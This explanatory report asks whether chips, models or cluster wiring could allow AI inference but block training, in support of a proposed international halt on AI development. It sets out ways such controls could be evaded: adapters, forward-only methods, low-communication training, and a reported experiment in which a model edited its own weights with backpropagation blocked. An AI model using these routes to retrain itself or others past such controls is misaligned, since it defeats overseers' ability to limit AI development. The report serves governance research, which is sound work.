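# Can hardware or model design prevent a neural network from being trained?

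## What training needs that running a model does not

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The language models behind today's chatbots have billions of them. Inference means running the model on an input to get an output, which leaves the weights unchanged. Training means changing the weights so that the model does better on some measure. Both usually run on the same kind of chip, but training requires more of the machine. Several groups of researchers have proposed computers, chips or models that would allow inference but not training. Such a machine could still answer questions and write code, but neither a person nor an AI system running on it could use it to make a better model.

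The idea appeals mainly to people who want to halt the development of AI but keep using it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with that aim, to be led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group which argues that building AI far smarter than humans with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24, while existing models would stay in use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft gives a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, the further training a model gets after its first long run.

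Signatories to an agreement that bans training but allows inference would have to tell the two apart, and present hardware gives them little help. Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report on verification points out, so a government needs some way to check a claim that chips are used only for inference. Chips that could only run models would make that check much easier. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists inference-only hardware among the means of carrying out a halt. It defines this as hardware "incapable of efficient model training" and rates its readiness as medium, meaning that real-world use still needs significant effort. Models that nobody can train further get the paper's lowest rating, which is for ideas without a working prototype.

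Scher and colleagues stress that the halt must come before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, or one that could automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well.

### One layer and one training step

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a table of weights W. It passes the result, y = Wx, to the next layer, usually after another simple operation. A layer with just two weights shows almost everything that separates training from inference. Let W = (0.5, −1) and x = (2, 1).

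Inference is one line of arithmetic: y = 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The machine can now forget x.

Suppose the right answer was 1. A training step then goes as follows.

1. The forward pass computes y = 0, exactly as in inference, but this time x has to stay in memory.
2. A loss function turns the error into a single number. Half the squared error is a common choice: L = ½(y − 1)² = 0.5. Its slope with respect to the output is y − 1 = −1, so raising the output would lower the loss.
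3. The backward pass works out how the loss would change if each weight were nudged. By the chain rule this is the slope times the input, −1 × (2, 1) = (−2, −1). That list is the gradient. The first weight has twice the effect of the second because it multiplies an input twice as large.
4. The update moves each weight a little way against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, W becomes (0.5 + 0.2, −1 + 0.1) = (0.7, −0.9).

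The layer now outputs 0.7 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.5 on the same input, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125. A second step of the same kind raises the output to 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875.

In a network with many layers, the backward pass must also compute how the error changes with the outputs of the layer before this one. It does this by multiplying the slope by the weights: −1 × (0.5, −1) = (−0.5, 1). These numbers are the earlier layer's error signal, which is used to compute that layer's gradient and the signal for the layer before it. This procedure, called backpropagation, is the standard way to compute the gradient of a whole network.

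### What the step adds

Each proposal for a machine that cannot train takes away at least one thing that the training step used and inference did not.

Inference needs one matrix product per layer, and backpropagation adds two more, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the signal to the layer before. Each product takes about 2 operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training therefore takes about 6 operations per weight and token, against 2 for inference. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook on large models, derives this figure, and *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, reaches the same count for a single layer. A model with 8 billion weights would need 16 billion operations to process a token and 48 billion to train on it. This factor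 of three is a modest obstacle. Training large models takes so much computation because of the number of tokens. The same model would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations only after training on about 21 trillion of them.

Training also needs writable weights. Inference only reads W, whereas the update had to replace 0.5 with 0.7, and a real training run makes such replacements many thousands of times. Etching a model permanently into a chip would prevent the etched weights from being changed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists changes to the weights in memory among the signs an inspector might use to recognise training.

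Training also requires storing activations, the intermediate values that a network produces while it processes an input. The gradient in the example was the slope times x, so the machine had to keep x until the backward pass. In a deep network, it has to keep the input of every layer for every token in the batch, the set of examples it processes before it updates the weights. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the case of GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights. The weights take 3 GB, and the activations for 32 passages of about a thousand tokens take 60 GB. Engineers can discard most of the activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them, which in this case reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. Without recomputation, *How To Scale Your Model* calculates, the activations for a batch of 4 million tokens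 in a 64-layer model would take 84 terabytes. Inference stores a cache of values for the text so far, which can reach several gigabytes for long texts, but the machine can discard the other intermediate values once the next layer has used them.

Training also needs memory for optimiser state. The example applied the raw gradient, but developers of large models mostly use a more elaborate rule, the best known being Adam. Adam keeps two extra numbers for every weight, a running average of past gradients and a running average of their squares, and uses them to size each step. Rajbhandari and colleagues count 16 bytes per weight for the usual arrangement: 2 for the weight in 16-bit form, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each of the two averages. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) itemises the memory a little differently and also reaches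 16. Its compressed version of Adam needs 7 bytes per weight, or 5 if the program discards each gradient as soon as it has used it, with no measured loss of quality on the paper's test tasks.

| Task, for a model with 8 billion weights | Bytes per weight | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|
| Running it | 2 | 16 GB |
| Training it, usual method | 16 | 128 GB |
| Training it, compressed (Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues) | 7 | 56 GB |
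| The same, discarding gradients after use | 5 | 40 GB |

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues measured total memory use when they trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 further. It peaked at 175 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB) with the ordinary method and 113 GiB with their compression. The eightfold gap between 16 and 128 GB therefore reflects common practice, and engineers can narrow it with effort. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that if 64 chips split all of this material between them, each needs to hold only a 64th of it, but traffic between the chips rises by 50%. In very large runs, the optimiser may not be the main use of memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a case in which the precise weights and the optimiser state together filled 16% of each chip's memory, while activations took the largest share.

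Training keeps a precise copy of each weight because the updates are small. If the memory in the example could hold only multiples of 0.5, the new weights 0.7 and −0.9 would round back to their old values of 0.5 and −1, and the layer would learn nothing. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues say that developers do the passes in 16 bits but add up the updates in 32 to avoid this kind of stagnation.

Finally, large training runs need fast links between chips. Usually, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model, works on its own examples, and averages its gradient with those from the other copies before the update, so that all the copies stay identical. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) reports that with a common method of averaging, each of N devices sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient. For 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, that is almost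 32 GB per device at every update when N is large.

Groups of chips running inference need to exchange very little data, since only text goes in and comes out. Scher and Thiergart estimated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, on groups of 128 chips. Without compression, each group would have to send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second during training, some 1.5 million times the roughly 85 kilobytes of text per second needed for inference. They estimated that methods that shrink gradients and exchange them less often would reduce the training figure to 13 megabytes per second, still about 150 times the inference figure. Limits on the links between groups would constrain large training runs but hardly affect small ones, because a model that fits within one group can train there without any such exchange.

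### Fine-tuning, adapters and self-training

Most training outside the big laboratories is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. It uses the same four steps, usually on far fewer tokens, so the total computation is usually small. Changing all the weights still takes as much memory per weight as the original training.

Training does not have to change all of a model's weights. An adapter is a small set of extra trainable weights attached to a model whose main weights stay fixed. In the two-weight example, an adapter can add weights A, starting at (0, 0), to the fixed weights W = (0.5, −1), so that the output is (W + A)x. The gradient for A is again (−2, −1). One step changes A to (0.2, 0.1) and the output to 0.5, the same output as when W itself was trained.

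That toy adapter is as large as the layer it corrects. LoRA, the common kind, saves space by building A as the product of two thin tables. For a square layer with 4,096 rows, W has about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA adapter of width 8 has 65,536, or 256 times fewer. At that ratio, an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model would have about 31 million weights and need half a gigabyte at 16 bytes each, on top of the 16 GB for running the model. Activations need further memory. The error signal also still has to travel back through the fixed layers, so the computation falls only from about 6 operations per weight and token to about 4. Adapters are an imperfect substitute for full training, and Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues caution that freezing most of the weights fundamentally changes how training proceeds. Still, the 128 GB figure overstates the memory barrier for anyone who can train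 an adapter instead.

In self-training, a model produces the data, scores or training code used to train it or its successor. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the model reads a passage, writes out its implications or turns it into questions and answers, and is then trained on the resulting text. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a method in which the model scores its own answers. The reward for each answer is the model's estimate of how likely that answer is, so the method needs no outside judge. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) reports that a model improved, mainly at conversation, by training on material it had generated itself. Where there are no right answers to check against, the quality of the scoring limits how far this can go. In self-training, the weights may change on the machine where the model runs or on another machine.

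*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can improve itself when gradient computation and all optimisers are blocked. A model with 27 billion weights had access to a copy of those weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and a small budget of test runs. It wrote code that altered some of its weights, compared the altered version with the original, and kept or withdrew the change. In the best of eight sessions, accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. In five of the eight, the model withdrew its edit. Smaller models of the same family made no edit or damaged themselves.

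This counts as training if training means changing a model's weights so that it does better, although the paper calls it improvement without training. It used forward passes and writable memory, but no backward pass, optimiser state or exchange of gradients. The gain is modest and the method is new, but the result shows that banning backpropagation is not the same as banning training.

A model can also perform better without any change to its weights. Examples placed in the input can teach it a task for the length of a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. It can also produce many attempts, or reason at greater length, before it answers. All of these methods would still work on a machine that could not train a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that rules which count only training computation miss these gains, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns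 that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

### What "blocked" can mean, and for whom

People who say that a machine "cannot train" may mean one of three things. The strictest meaning is that training is impossible, no matter what program is used or how long it runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses this meaning when it describes hardware that would make large training runs "physically or cryptographically infeasible".

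A weaker claim is that training is uneconomic, meaning possible in principle but too slow or costly to matter. Barnett and colleagues' definition of inference-only hardware is of this kind because it includes the word "efficient". Scher and Thiergart's aim for slow links between chips is similar: to make a large training run take perhaps a hundred times longer. An economic barrier can weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hundredfold handicap would disappear in a little over four years, which is one reason their treaty restricts research on training methods as well as training itself.

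The weakest claim is that training is detectable, meaning that the machine can still train a network but someone else will notice. Most verification schemes provide only detection, and its value depends on how people respond when they detect training.

How strict a block must be depends on whom it has to stop. An AI model acting alone can use only software and whatever its network connection can reach. It cannot open a chip package or swap a circuit board unless people do so for it, so a function missing from its hardware may hold it back even if a technician could restore the function in an afternoon. An ordinary user can handle the hardware but has a small budget, so a hundredfold slowdown would put most serious training out of reach. A company can pay for engineers and a great deal of waste. But it also has premises, employees and a legal existence, and MIRI remarks that domestic firms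 tend to be less willing than foreign governments to break the rules, so detection backed by a penalty may be enough to stop it.

Scher and Thiergart design for the hardest case, which is a state. They assume an opponent with ample money and skill that could easily afford to spend 20% more on training to disguise it as inference. MIRI thinks that the inference chips now on sale would probably be poor at the first long training run, if they managed it at all, but that a determined state might use them anyway. A state can also manufacture chips without the restriction. Detecting a state's training helps only if other states are prepared to act on what they find.

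## The case for fixing a model permanently in its chip

On an ordinary chip, a weight such as the 0.5 in the two-weight example is a number in memory, and any program with access to that memory can overwrite it. Designers can instead make the 0.5 part of the circuit, for example by running a wire to one place rather than another. Software cannot move a wire, so no program could train the weights in the circuit, however long it ran.

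Other locks on a chip depend on bug-free code and keys that stay secret, but weights fixed in the chip's wiring are protected without either. An AI model acting alone could find every flaw in the operating system and still have no way to change them. People with physical access to the chip could do little more, because a laboratory can cut or join a few wires on a finished chip with an ion beam, but a language model has billions of weights. To change them all, the owner would have to order new chips from a factory, which takes months and costs millions of dollars.

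The fixed circuit would be of little use for training a different model either. Computing a gradient requires multiplying two numbers that both change from one example to the next, and the circuit can only multiply by a fixed number such as 0.5. It also works in only one direction, adding up what all the inputs contribute to each output, while the backward pass has to add up what all the output errors imply for each input. The part of the chip that does most of the computation in inference could therefore do only the forward pass of training.

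All of this is an inference from how the chips work. Their designers want speed and low power consumption, and none of the papers and announcements about the main designs proposes using the chips to prevent training.

### How a weight becomes a circuit

Running a language model takes little arithmetic per weight but moves a lot of data. To produce one token for one user, an ordinary chip fetches the weights from memory, uses each one once, and must fetch them again for the next token. Li (2025) calculates in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* that a model with 7 billion weights of 2 bytes each needs about 2.24 joules per token to fetch its 14 GB of weights. At 20 tokens a second, fetching alone would draw about 45 watts. In Li's model of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, an 8-bit multiplication and addition takes 201 picojoules, of which 160 go to reading the weight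 from memory and 1 to the arithmetic. A data centre uses less energy per token because it can use each fetched weight for many users' conversations at once, but the energy needed for fetching is the main reason for building weights into a chip.

One way to fix a model permanently in a chip is to use mask ROM. A factory builds a chip in layers and prints the pattern of each layer through a template called a mask. Mask ROM stores data in one of these patterns, where a connection in a certain spot can stand for a 1 and a gap for a 0. Old video game cartridges worked like this. For a neural network, designers put the ROM right beside the arithmetic circuits, so each weight travels almost no distance.

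*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or +1. Each end of a transistor connects to one of three lines, one for each value, so a single transistor stores two weights. The circuit next to it reads each weight and then adds the input to a running total, subtracts it or skips it, so it needs no multiplier.

The other way is to build a separate multiplier for each weight that can multiply only by that number. Li gives the example of 0.375, which is a quarter plus an eighth. Dividing a binary number by 4 or 8 shifts its digits, which a chip can do by connecting the wires a few places over. Multiplying by 0.375 therefore takes one adder, about 16 logic gates, while a general multiplier takes about 250. Some weights can use subtraction instead. For example, 7 times a number is 8 times the number minus the number itself. A weight of zero needs no circuit.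 The layer with weights (0.5, −1) would need only a shift of wires and one subtraction, and changing its weights to (0.7, −0.9) would require a different circuit.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a more compact arrangement for 4-bit weights, which can take only 16 different values. Each output of a layer gets a circuit with 16 regions, one per value. The wire from each input runs to the region for its weight, so the weights exist only as the routes of the wires. If three inputs of 3, 5 and 2 all have a weight of 0.5, the circuit adds them to get 10 and then multiplies once instead of three times. In the model that Liu and colleagues chose, each output has 2,880 inputs, so 16 multipliers replace 2,880.

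Hardwiring saves energy but takes up a lot of space, because every weight needs its own piece of the chip. An ordinary chip can use the same multiplier for thousands of weights in turn. Li tested this on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip that engineers use to test designs. The ordinary version of a small network with 16,384 weights used 21% of the FPGA's logic, while the hardwired version would have needed 321% and did not fit. The hardwired multipliers were smaller, by 45%, only when Li compared equal numbers of multipliers, 64 of each kind.

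Engineers sometimes call weights "fixed" in a weaker sense. On the Apple Neural Engine, for example, only the compiler, which prepares a model for the chip, treats the weights as constants.

### One working chip and three designs

Only one of the four main designs exists as a chip that runs a language model. Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, built the chip, HC1, around Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process, and at 815 square millimetres it is close to the largest chip that a factory can print in one piece. Taalas says HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports the company's claim that this is 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, at a tenth of the power. Taalas, which sells the technology, took these measurements on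 its own test chip. A second chip, HC2, is meant for models of about 20 billion weights.

| Design | Model | Process and area | What exists | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 6 nm, 815 mm² | Working chip | About 17,000 tokens/s for one user |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture (Li) | Llama 2 7B | 28 nm, 3,680 to 7,885 mm² on 8 to 18 chips | Simulation and small FPGA tests | 10 to 20 tokens/s with a laptop processor |
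| Hardwired-Neuron unit (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-oss 120B | 5 nm, 13,232 mm² on 16 chips | Layout and simulation | 249,960 tokens/s over up to 216 conversations |
| BitROM (Zhang and colleagues) | Falcon3 1B | 14 nm, 1,671 mm² plus 1,024 mm² for conversation memory | 65 nm layout and simulation, scaled to 14 nm | None given in tokens/s |

The Hardwired-Neuron unit is the most ambitious of these, since it would hold GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI about 15 times the size of the model in HC1. Liu and colleagues worked out the design in detail on paper. Their layout passed the standard checks that a factory requires, and they simulated the links among the 16 chips. The total speed, divided among 216 conversations, is about 1,160 tokens a second for each. The density they claim is at least realistic, since HC1 fits about 10 million weights into a square millimetre and the Hardwired-Neuron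 unit would fit about 9 million on a slightly finer process.

The other two papers deserve more caution. Both show how fixed weights can work, but neither gives a reliable size for a finished chip. Li's formula gives 850 square millimetres for a model with 1.1 billion weights. The paper then reduces this to 520 through "optimized synthesis", but the formula needs 528 just to store the bits. Zhang and colleagues estimate 1,671 square millimetres for their smallest model on a 14-nanometre process. But the storage density they report for their much coarser 65-nanometre layout implies only about 320 square millimetres for a billion weights, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.

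AMD, a large chipmaker, has since invested in the idea by buying Taalas. It announced the agreement on 6 August 2026 and said the purpose was better performance and efficiency at inference (AMD, 2026). *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, dates the completion to 17 November and, citing AMD's quarterly report, gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and shares. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet. According to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian report, AMD has not said which of its products will contain the technology or when they will go on sale.

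AMD plans to run the Taalas chips alongside its own Instinct GPUs in the same systems. Those GPUs can train models by changing any weights in their memory, so the fixed chip would help prevent training only if the GPUs were absent or restricted in some other way. Li's design has a similar but smaller gap. The chip itself contains no memory, and an ordinary processor next to it stores the conversation and computes attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. That processor can run any program, including one that trains a small network.

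### What remains rewritable

A useful chip of this kind needs rewritable memory as well as fixed weights, because the cache of values for the text so far grows with every token. HC1 has rewritable memory for this cache. Each of the 16 chips in the Hardwired-Neuron unit has 320 MB of such memory on the chip and more beside it. Fixing the weights also does not prevent in-context learning.

HC1 also has rewritable memory for adapters. The fixed circuit computes Wx, a second circuit computes the adapter's correction Ax from weights in that memory, and the chip adds the two. As in the earlier two-weight example, the output is the same as if training had changed W itself. So although nobody can train the weights in the wires, someone with the right adapter can still change how the chip behaves.

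A wider adapter can change a model more. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a LoRA adapter of width 8 reduces the inputs to 8 numbers, then uses those numbers to combine 8 fixed patterns into a correction for the outputs. The adapter can adjust what the layer does but can replace very little of it. An adapter of width 4,096 could cancel the layer's original weights completely and put any other layer in their place, though it would need twice as many weights as the layer has. The amount of adapter memory on a fixed-weight chip therefore limits how much of the model anyone can rewrite. An adapter also cannot add layers or change the order in which the circuits operate.

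Zhang and colleagues measured how small adapters affect the models they want to put into ROM. They gave the Falcon3 models adapters of width 16, with 0.2 to 0.3% as many weights as the model, each stored in 6 bits. For the version with 7 billion weights, that comes to about 12 MB. On SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions about a passage, the share of its answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 3.8% to 12.1%. On DROP, which tests reading with some reasoning, its score rose from 10.8 to 15.1. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, barely changed, falling from 15.10 to 14.84 on one collection of ordinary articles. These models had plenty of room to improve because they did badly at the tasks without adapters, so the results are little guide to what an adapter could do for a strong model.

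In the same experiments, an adapter's placement mattered more than its size. Zhang and colleagues got the rise to 12.1% with adapters on three of the seven weight tables in each block of layers. Adapters on the other four tables used more weights but left the score at 3.9%, almost where it started. Adapters on all seven raised it to 13.6%. A designer who wanted to allow as little tuning as possible could connect the adapter memory only where it has little effect, but one test on one model is weak evidence that this would work.

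The fixed circuits cannot carry out the backward pass, so someone would normally train an adapter on another machine that holds a copy of the model and then load it onto the chip. For HC1 this is easy, because Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and a single large GPU can train an adapter for it. Training methods that use only forward passes might avoid the need for a second copy, and a chip that produces 17,000 tokens a second could run a great many such passes.

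If the weights were secret and existed only inside the chips, an outsider would first have to extract them, and Li's security argument concerns this kind of theft. Li estimates that copying a model from a GPU takes less than an hour with ordinary software, whereas reading it from the layers of a chip would take experts three to six months and cost over $50,000. Measuring the chip's power consumption over millions of cycles might cost less, since fixed weights produce the same electrical pattern every time. Extraction would be a serious obstacle to an ordinary user but a small one to a company or a state. The model's developer would have a copy anyway.

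A chip without adapter memory would close this gap, but its buyers could adapt the model to their own documents or tasks only through the text they give it. They would also lose the only way to correct the model's behavior internally after the chip leaves the factory. Designers, however, are moving toward rewritable memory. BitROM includes adapters from the start, and Liu and colleagues list them as future work. Li suggests a hybrid chip with 30 to 40% of the weights in rewritable memory, which would keep most of the energy savings and allow some fine-tuning. A government that wanted to rely on fixed-weight chips would probably have to specify how much rewritable memory they may contain and which circuits it may feed.

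It would also have to look beyond adapters. In the Hardwired-Neuron unit, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers are in rewritable memory. These tables are also weights, and training them would change how the model processes every token.

### A new chip for every model

A fixed-weight chip becomes obsolete with its model. Li recommends the design for models that stay in service for one or two years, such as those for medical diagnosis or the analysis of legal documents, but admits that Meta replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 after three months. The model in HC1 dates from 2024, and far better ones have appeared since.

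The cost of a replacement depends mostly on the masks. Liu and colleagues calculate that GPT-oss 120B would cover 176,000 square millimetres if each weight had its own multiplier, and that the masks would cost over $6 billion because every part of that area would have a different pattern. Their own design puts the weights only into some of the upper layers of wiring, which do not need the most expensive kind of mask, so all 16 chips can share 60 of about 70 masks. They estimate $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later one with new weights. The same method would cost about $38 million for a model with 8 billion weights and $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Masks are much cheaper on older processes (Li puts a set at $2 to 3 million at 28 nanometres), but a large model would then need far more silicon.

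Taalas works on a similar principle. SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the more than 100 layers in its chips change from one model to the next, and that the company needs roughly two months to reach tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. According to the Russian report, the new chip itself takes two months, which would be remarkably fast. Even if that is right, a change that takes minutes on a GPU would take about three months once testing and delivery are included.

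Fixing a model in its chip may still save money for a company with enough users. Liu and colleagues compare their unit with a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs over three years. The cluster would cost $530 million, while their unit would cost $186 million if the model never changed or $275 million if it were updated twice. These totals assume that the unit matches its simulated speeds in practice and that there is enough demand to use them.

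The consequences of a mistake are harder to estimate. Suppose users discover, a month after delivery, a kind of prompt that gets the model to help with a dangerous task. The developer of an ordinary model can retrain it and send out new weights the same week, but the owner of a fixed-weight chip would have to filter its inputs and outputs, load an adapter if the chip accepts one, or throw the chip away. Fixing the weights in the wiring protects the model from tampering, but it also preserves every fault the model had when it went to the factory, so a developer would need to test a model much more thoroughly before manufacturing the chip.

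Some of these drawbacks would shrink under a halt like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Few new models would appear, so a chip might stay useful for as long as the hardware lasted. A halt would also give governments a reason to accept slower repairs in exchange for weights that nobody can change. But fixed-weight chips would have to replace GPUs to have this effect, and AMD currently intends to sell them alongside GPUs.

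## The case for chips and clusters that train badly

A less drastic proposal is to keep the weights in ordinary memory, so that owners can still repair or replace a model, but make training so slow and wasteful that large runs aren't worthwhile. Its supporters accept that engineers could still train something on such hardware, but they want to stop the largest runs, in which thousands of chips work together for months. A hundredfold slowdown would stretch a three-minute experiment to five hours, which most people could tolerate, but it would stretch a three-month run to 25 years.

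Designers could build the handicap into each chip or into the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart examine both options and have more confidence in the second.

### Inference-only chips

Their entry on "inference-only manufacturing" describes chips that are especially efficient at inference but not optimised for training, such as Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu. They rate the feasibility as medium and expect development to take one to four years. They warn that owners could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, and point to a blog post about doing so with Inferentia. Inspectors who find such chips in a data centre therefore learn little about whether the operator trains models. Designers would have to make the chips bad at training on purpose, which chipmakers have little commercial reason to do.

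Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful elsewhere in the same report, where they say the task may prove "extremely difficult or effectively impossible", partly because researchers could invent new training methods that suit whatever the chips can still do. They also estimate a lead time of two years or more, plus the time factories would need to make these chips a substantial share of the world's computing power. These doubts concern an opponent with the resources of a state. Scher and Thiergart think some existing inference chips could already be very useful for regulating domestic companies.

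One way to make a chip worse at training is to fix the order of its operations. At each layer, such a chip multiplies the input x by the weights W and passes the result y to the next layer. To get the gradient, training must also multiply the error by the stored input, and the fixed sequence has no step that does this. Scher and Thiergart think some chips now on sale may be poor enough at training for this reason.

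A skilled opponent could approximate the missing operations with the ones the chip has, or send them to other chips. In the second case, the inference chips could do at most a third of the arithmetic, because the forward pass accounts for only 2 of the 6 operations per weight and token. A state with some hidden GPUs could therefore train at most one and a half times as fast by adding inference chips, and it would have to move the activations of every layer from one kind of chip to the other.

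Another option is to give the chip too little memory for the activations and optimiser state used in training. If a chip has just enough memory to run a model, it can train a model at most an eighth that size by the usual method. The compressed optimiser of Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues raises the limit to as much as two fifths. Both limits are lower once activations are counted.

Useful inference also needs spare memory. The caches for ten long conversations can take tens of gigabytes, about as much as compressed training of an 8-billion-weight model would add. Cutting this memory makes the chip worse at inference, its permitted job. A memory limit also does little to prevent training unless the links between chips are slow too, because chips can split the data that training keeps in memory.

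Designers could also use networking equipment that lets data pass only from a model's early layers to its late ones, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. A model that is too big for one group of chips can run on a chain of groups, where the first holds the early layers and the last holds the late ones. In inference, activations move down the chain, but in training the error signal also has to come back up.

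The equipment would need one exception, a return path for text, because each token a language model generates must go back to the first group before the model can produce the next. A token takes only about 17 bits, while the error signal for one token in Llama 3.1 405B is 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, over 15,000 times as much data. A return path just fast enough for text would therefore be almost useless for backpropagation.

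The rule would not stop an error signal from travelling within a group. The last group produces the output, so it can compute the error and train the layers it holds. If a whole model fits into one group, the chain does not hinder its training. Scher and Thiergart expect one-way flow to require custom networking equipment and say it is unclear how easily an operator could evade the restriction.

### Fast groups with slow links between them

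The proposal with the most detailed engineering restricts the links between chips rather than the chips themselves. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp of RAND, an American research institute, and colleagues discussed the "Fixed Set", in which a factory builds each chip so that it can exchange data quickly only with a small, permanent set of others. Scher and Thiergart use 128 chips as their example. A group of that size can run the largest models efficiently, but a big training run needs fast data exchange among thousands of chips.

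For a model with 70 billion weights, each gradient a group has to send is 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight, while text takes only about 2 bytes per token.

| Speed of the link | Time to send one gradient | Tokens of text it could carry each second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s (fast link inside a data centre) | 2.8 seconds | 24 billion |
| 100 MB/s | 23 minutes | 47 million |
| 7.5 MB/s (typical home upload) | 5.2 hours | 3.5 million |
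| 125 KB/s (limit suggested by Scher and Thiergart) | 13 days | 59,000 |

Each step in Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B took about 6 seconds. If every step also included a 23-minute wait for a gradient, a three-month run would take more than 50 years. The same link could carry far more text than 128 chips can produce.

Scher and Thiergart rate the Fixed Set as medium in feasibility and estimate three to five years of development, because factories would have to make new chips. Operators could impose the same limit much sooner by cabling a data centre so that each group of 128 chips has fast cables inside it and one slow link to the outside. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the arrangement without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart rate this version as high in feasibility, with at most two years of development. Barnett and colleagues also give data-centre-level restrictions their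 top grade for readiness, above inference-only hardware. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a third version that encrypts the traffic between chips, which could limit how many of them can work together.

Because cables are easy to change, governments could tighten the limit as training methods improve, or lift it if large runs became safe. But a government that wanted to leave the agreement could also rewire its data centres quickly, whereas a limit built into the chips would outlast a change of policy.

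MIRI's draft treaty would allow limits of this kind. Its article on chip use, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, requires continuous on-site verification at declared clusters. The treaty's inspection body may restrict bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrives) between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data centre, "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". The article sets no figures, so the body could adjust the limits over time. If the body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about some hardware, the owner must switch that hardware off.

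The same article allows caps on the rate of arithmetic. Arithmetic is the bottleneck in training, whereas a model writing text for one user is limited by how fast it can fetch weights. A cap just above what that writing requires would therefore slow training much more than a single conversation. It would also slow the reading of long documents and make it harder to serve many users at once.

Slow links would inconvenience legitimate users too. At 125 KB/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a group of chips would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that opens a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. Pictures and video take far more data than text, so many groups might have to produce text only. Because a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for a hidden training run, each group might also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

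### Training that rarely exchanges data

The main objection is that chips do not have to exchange gradients at every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of 671 billion weights over home internet connections would take 5,000 years with the ordinary method. Yet several companies have trained models with billions of weights over the internet, mostly using variants of DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023.

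*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, sets out the original algorithm before extending it:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains alone for a number of steps on its own share of the data, with an ordinary optimiser such as a variant of Adam.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends out the difference.
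4. The groups average these differences, treat the average as if it were a gradient, and use it to update the shared weights.
5. Every group takes the new shared weights and begins again.

Suppose two groups start with the weights (0.5, −1) and train separately, one reaching (0.7, −0.9) and the other (0.6, −1.1). Subtracting each result from the starting weights gives (−0.2, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), which average to (−0.15, 0). Subtracting this average from the starting weights gives (0.65, −1), the midpoint of the two results. Douillard and colleagues found that the model is much better if the update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum.

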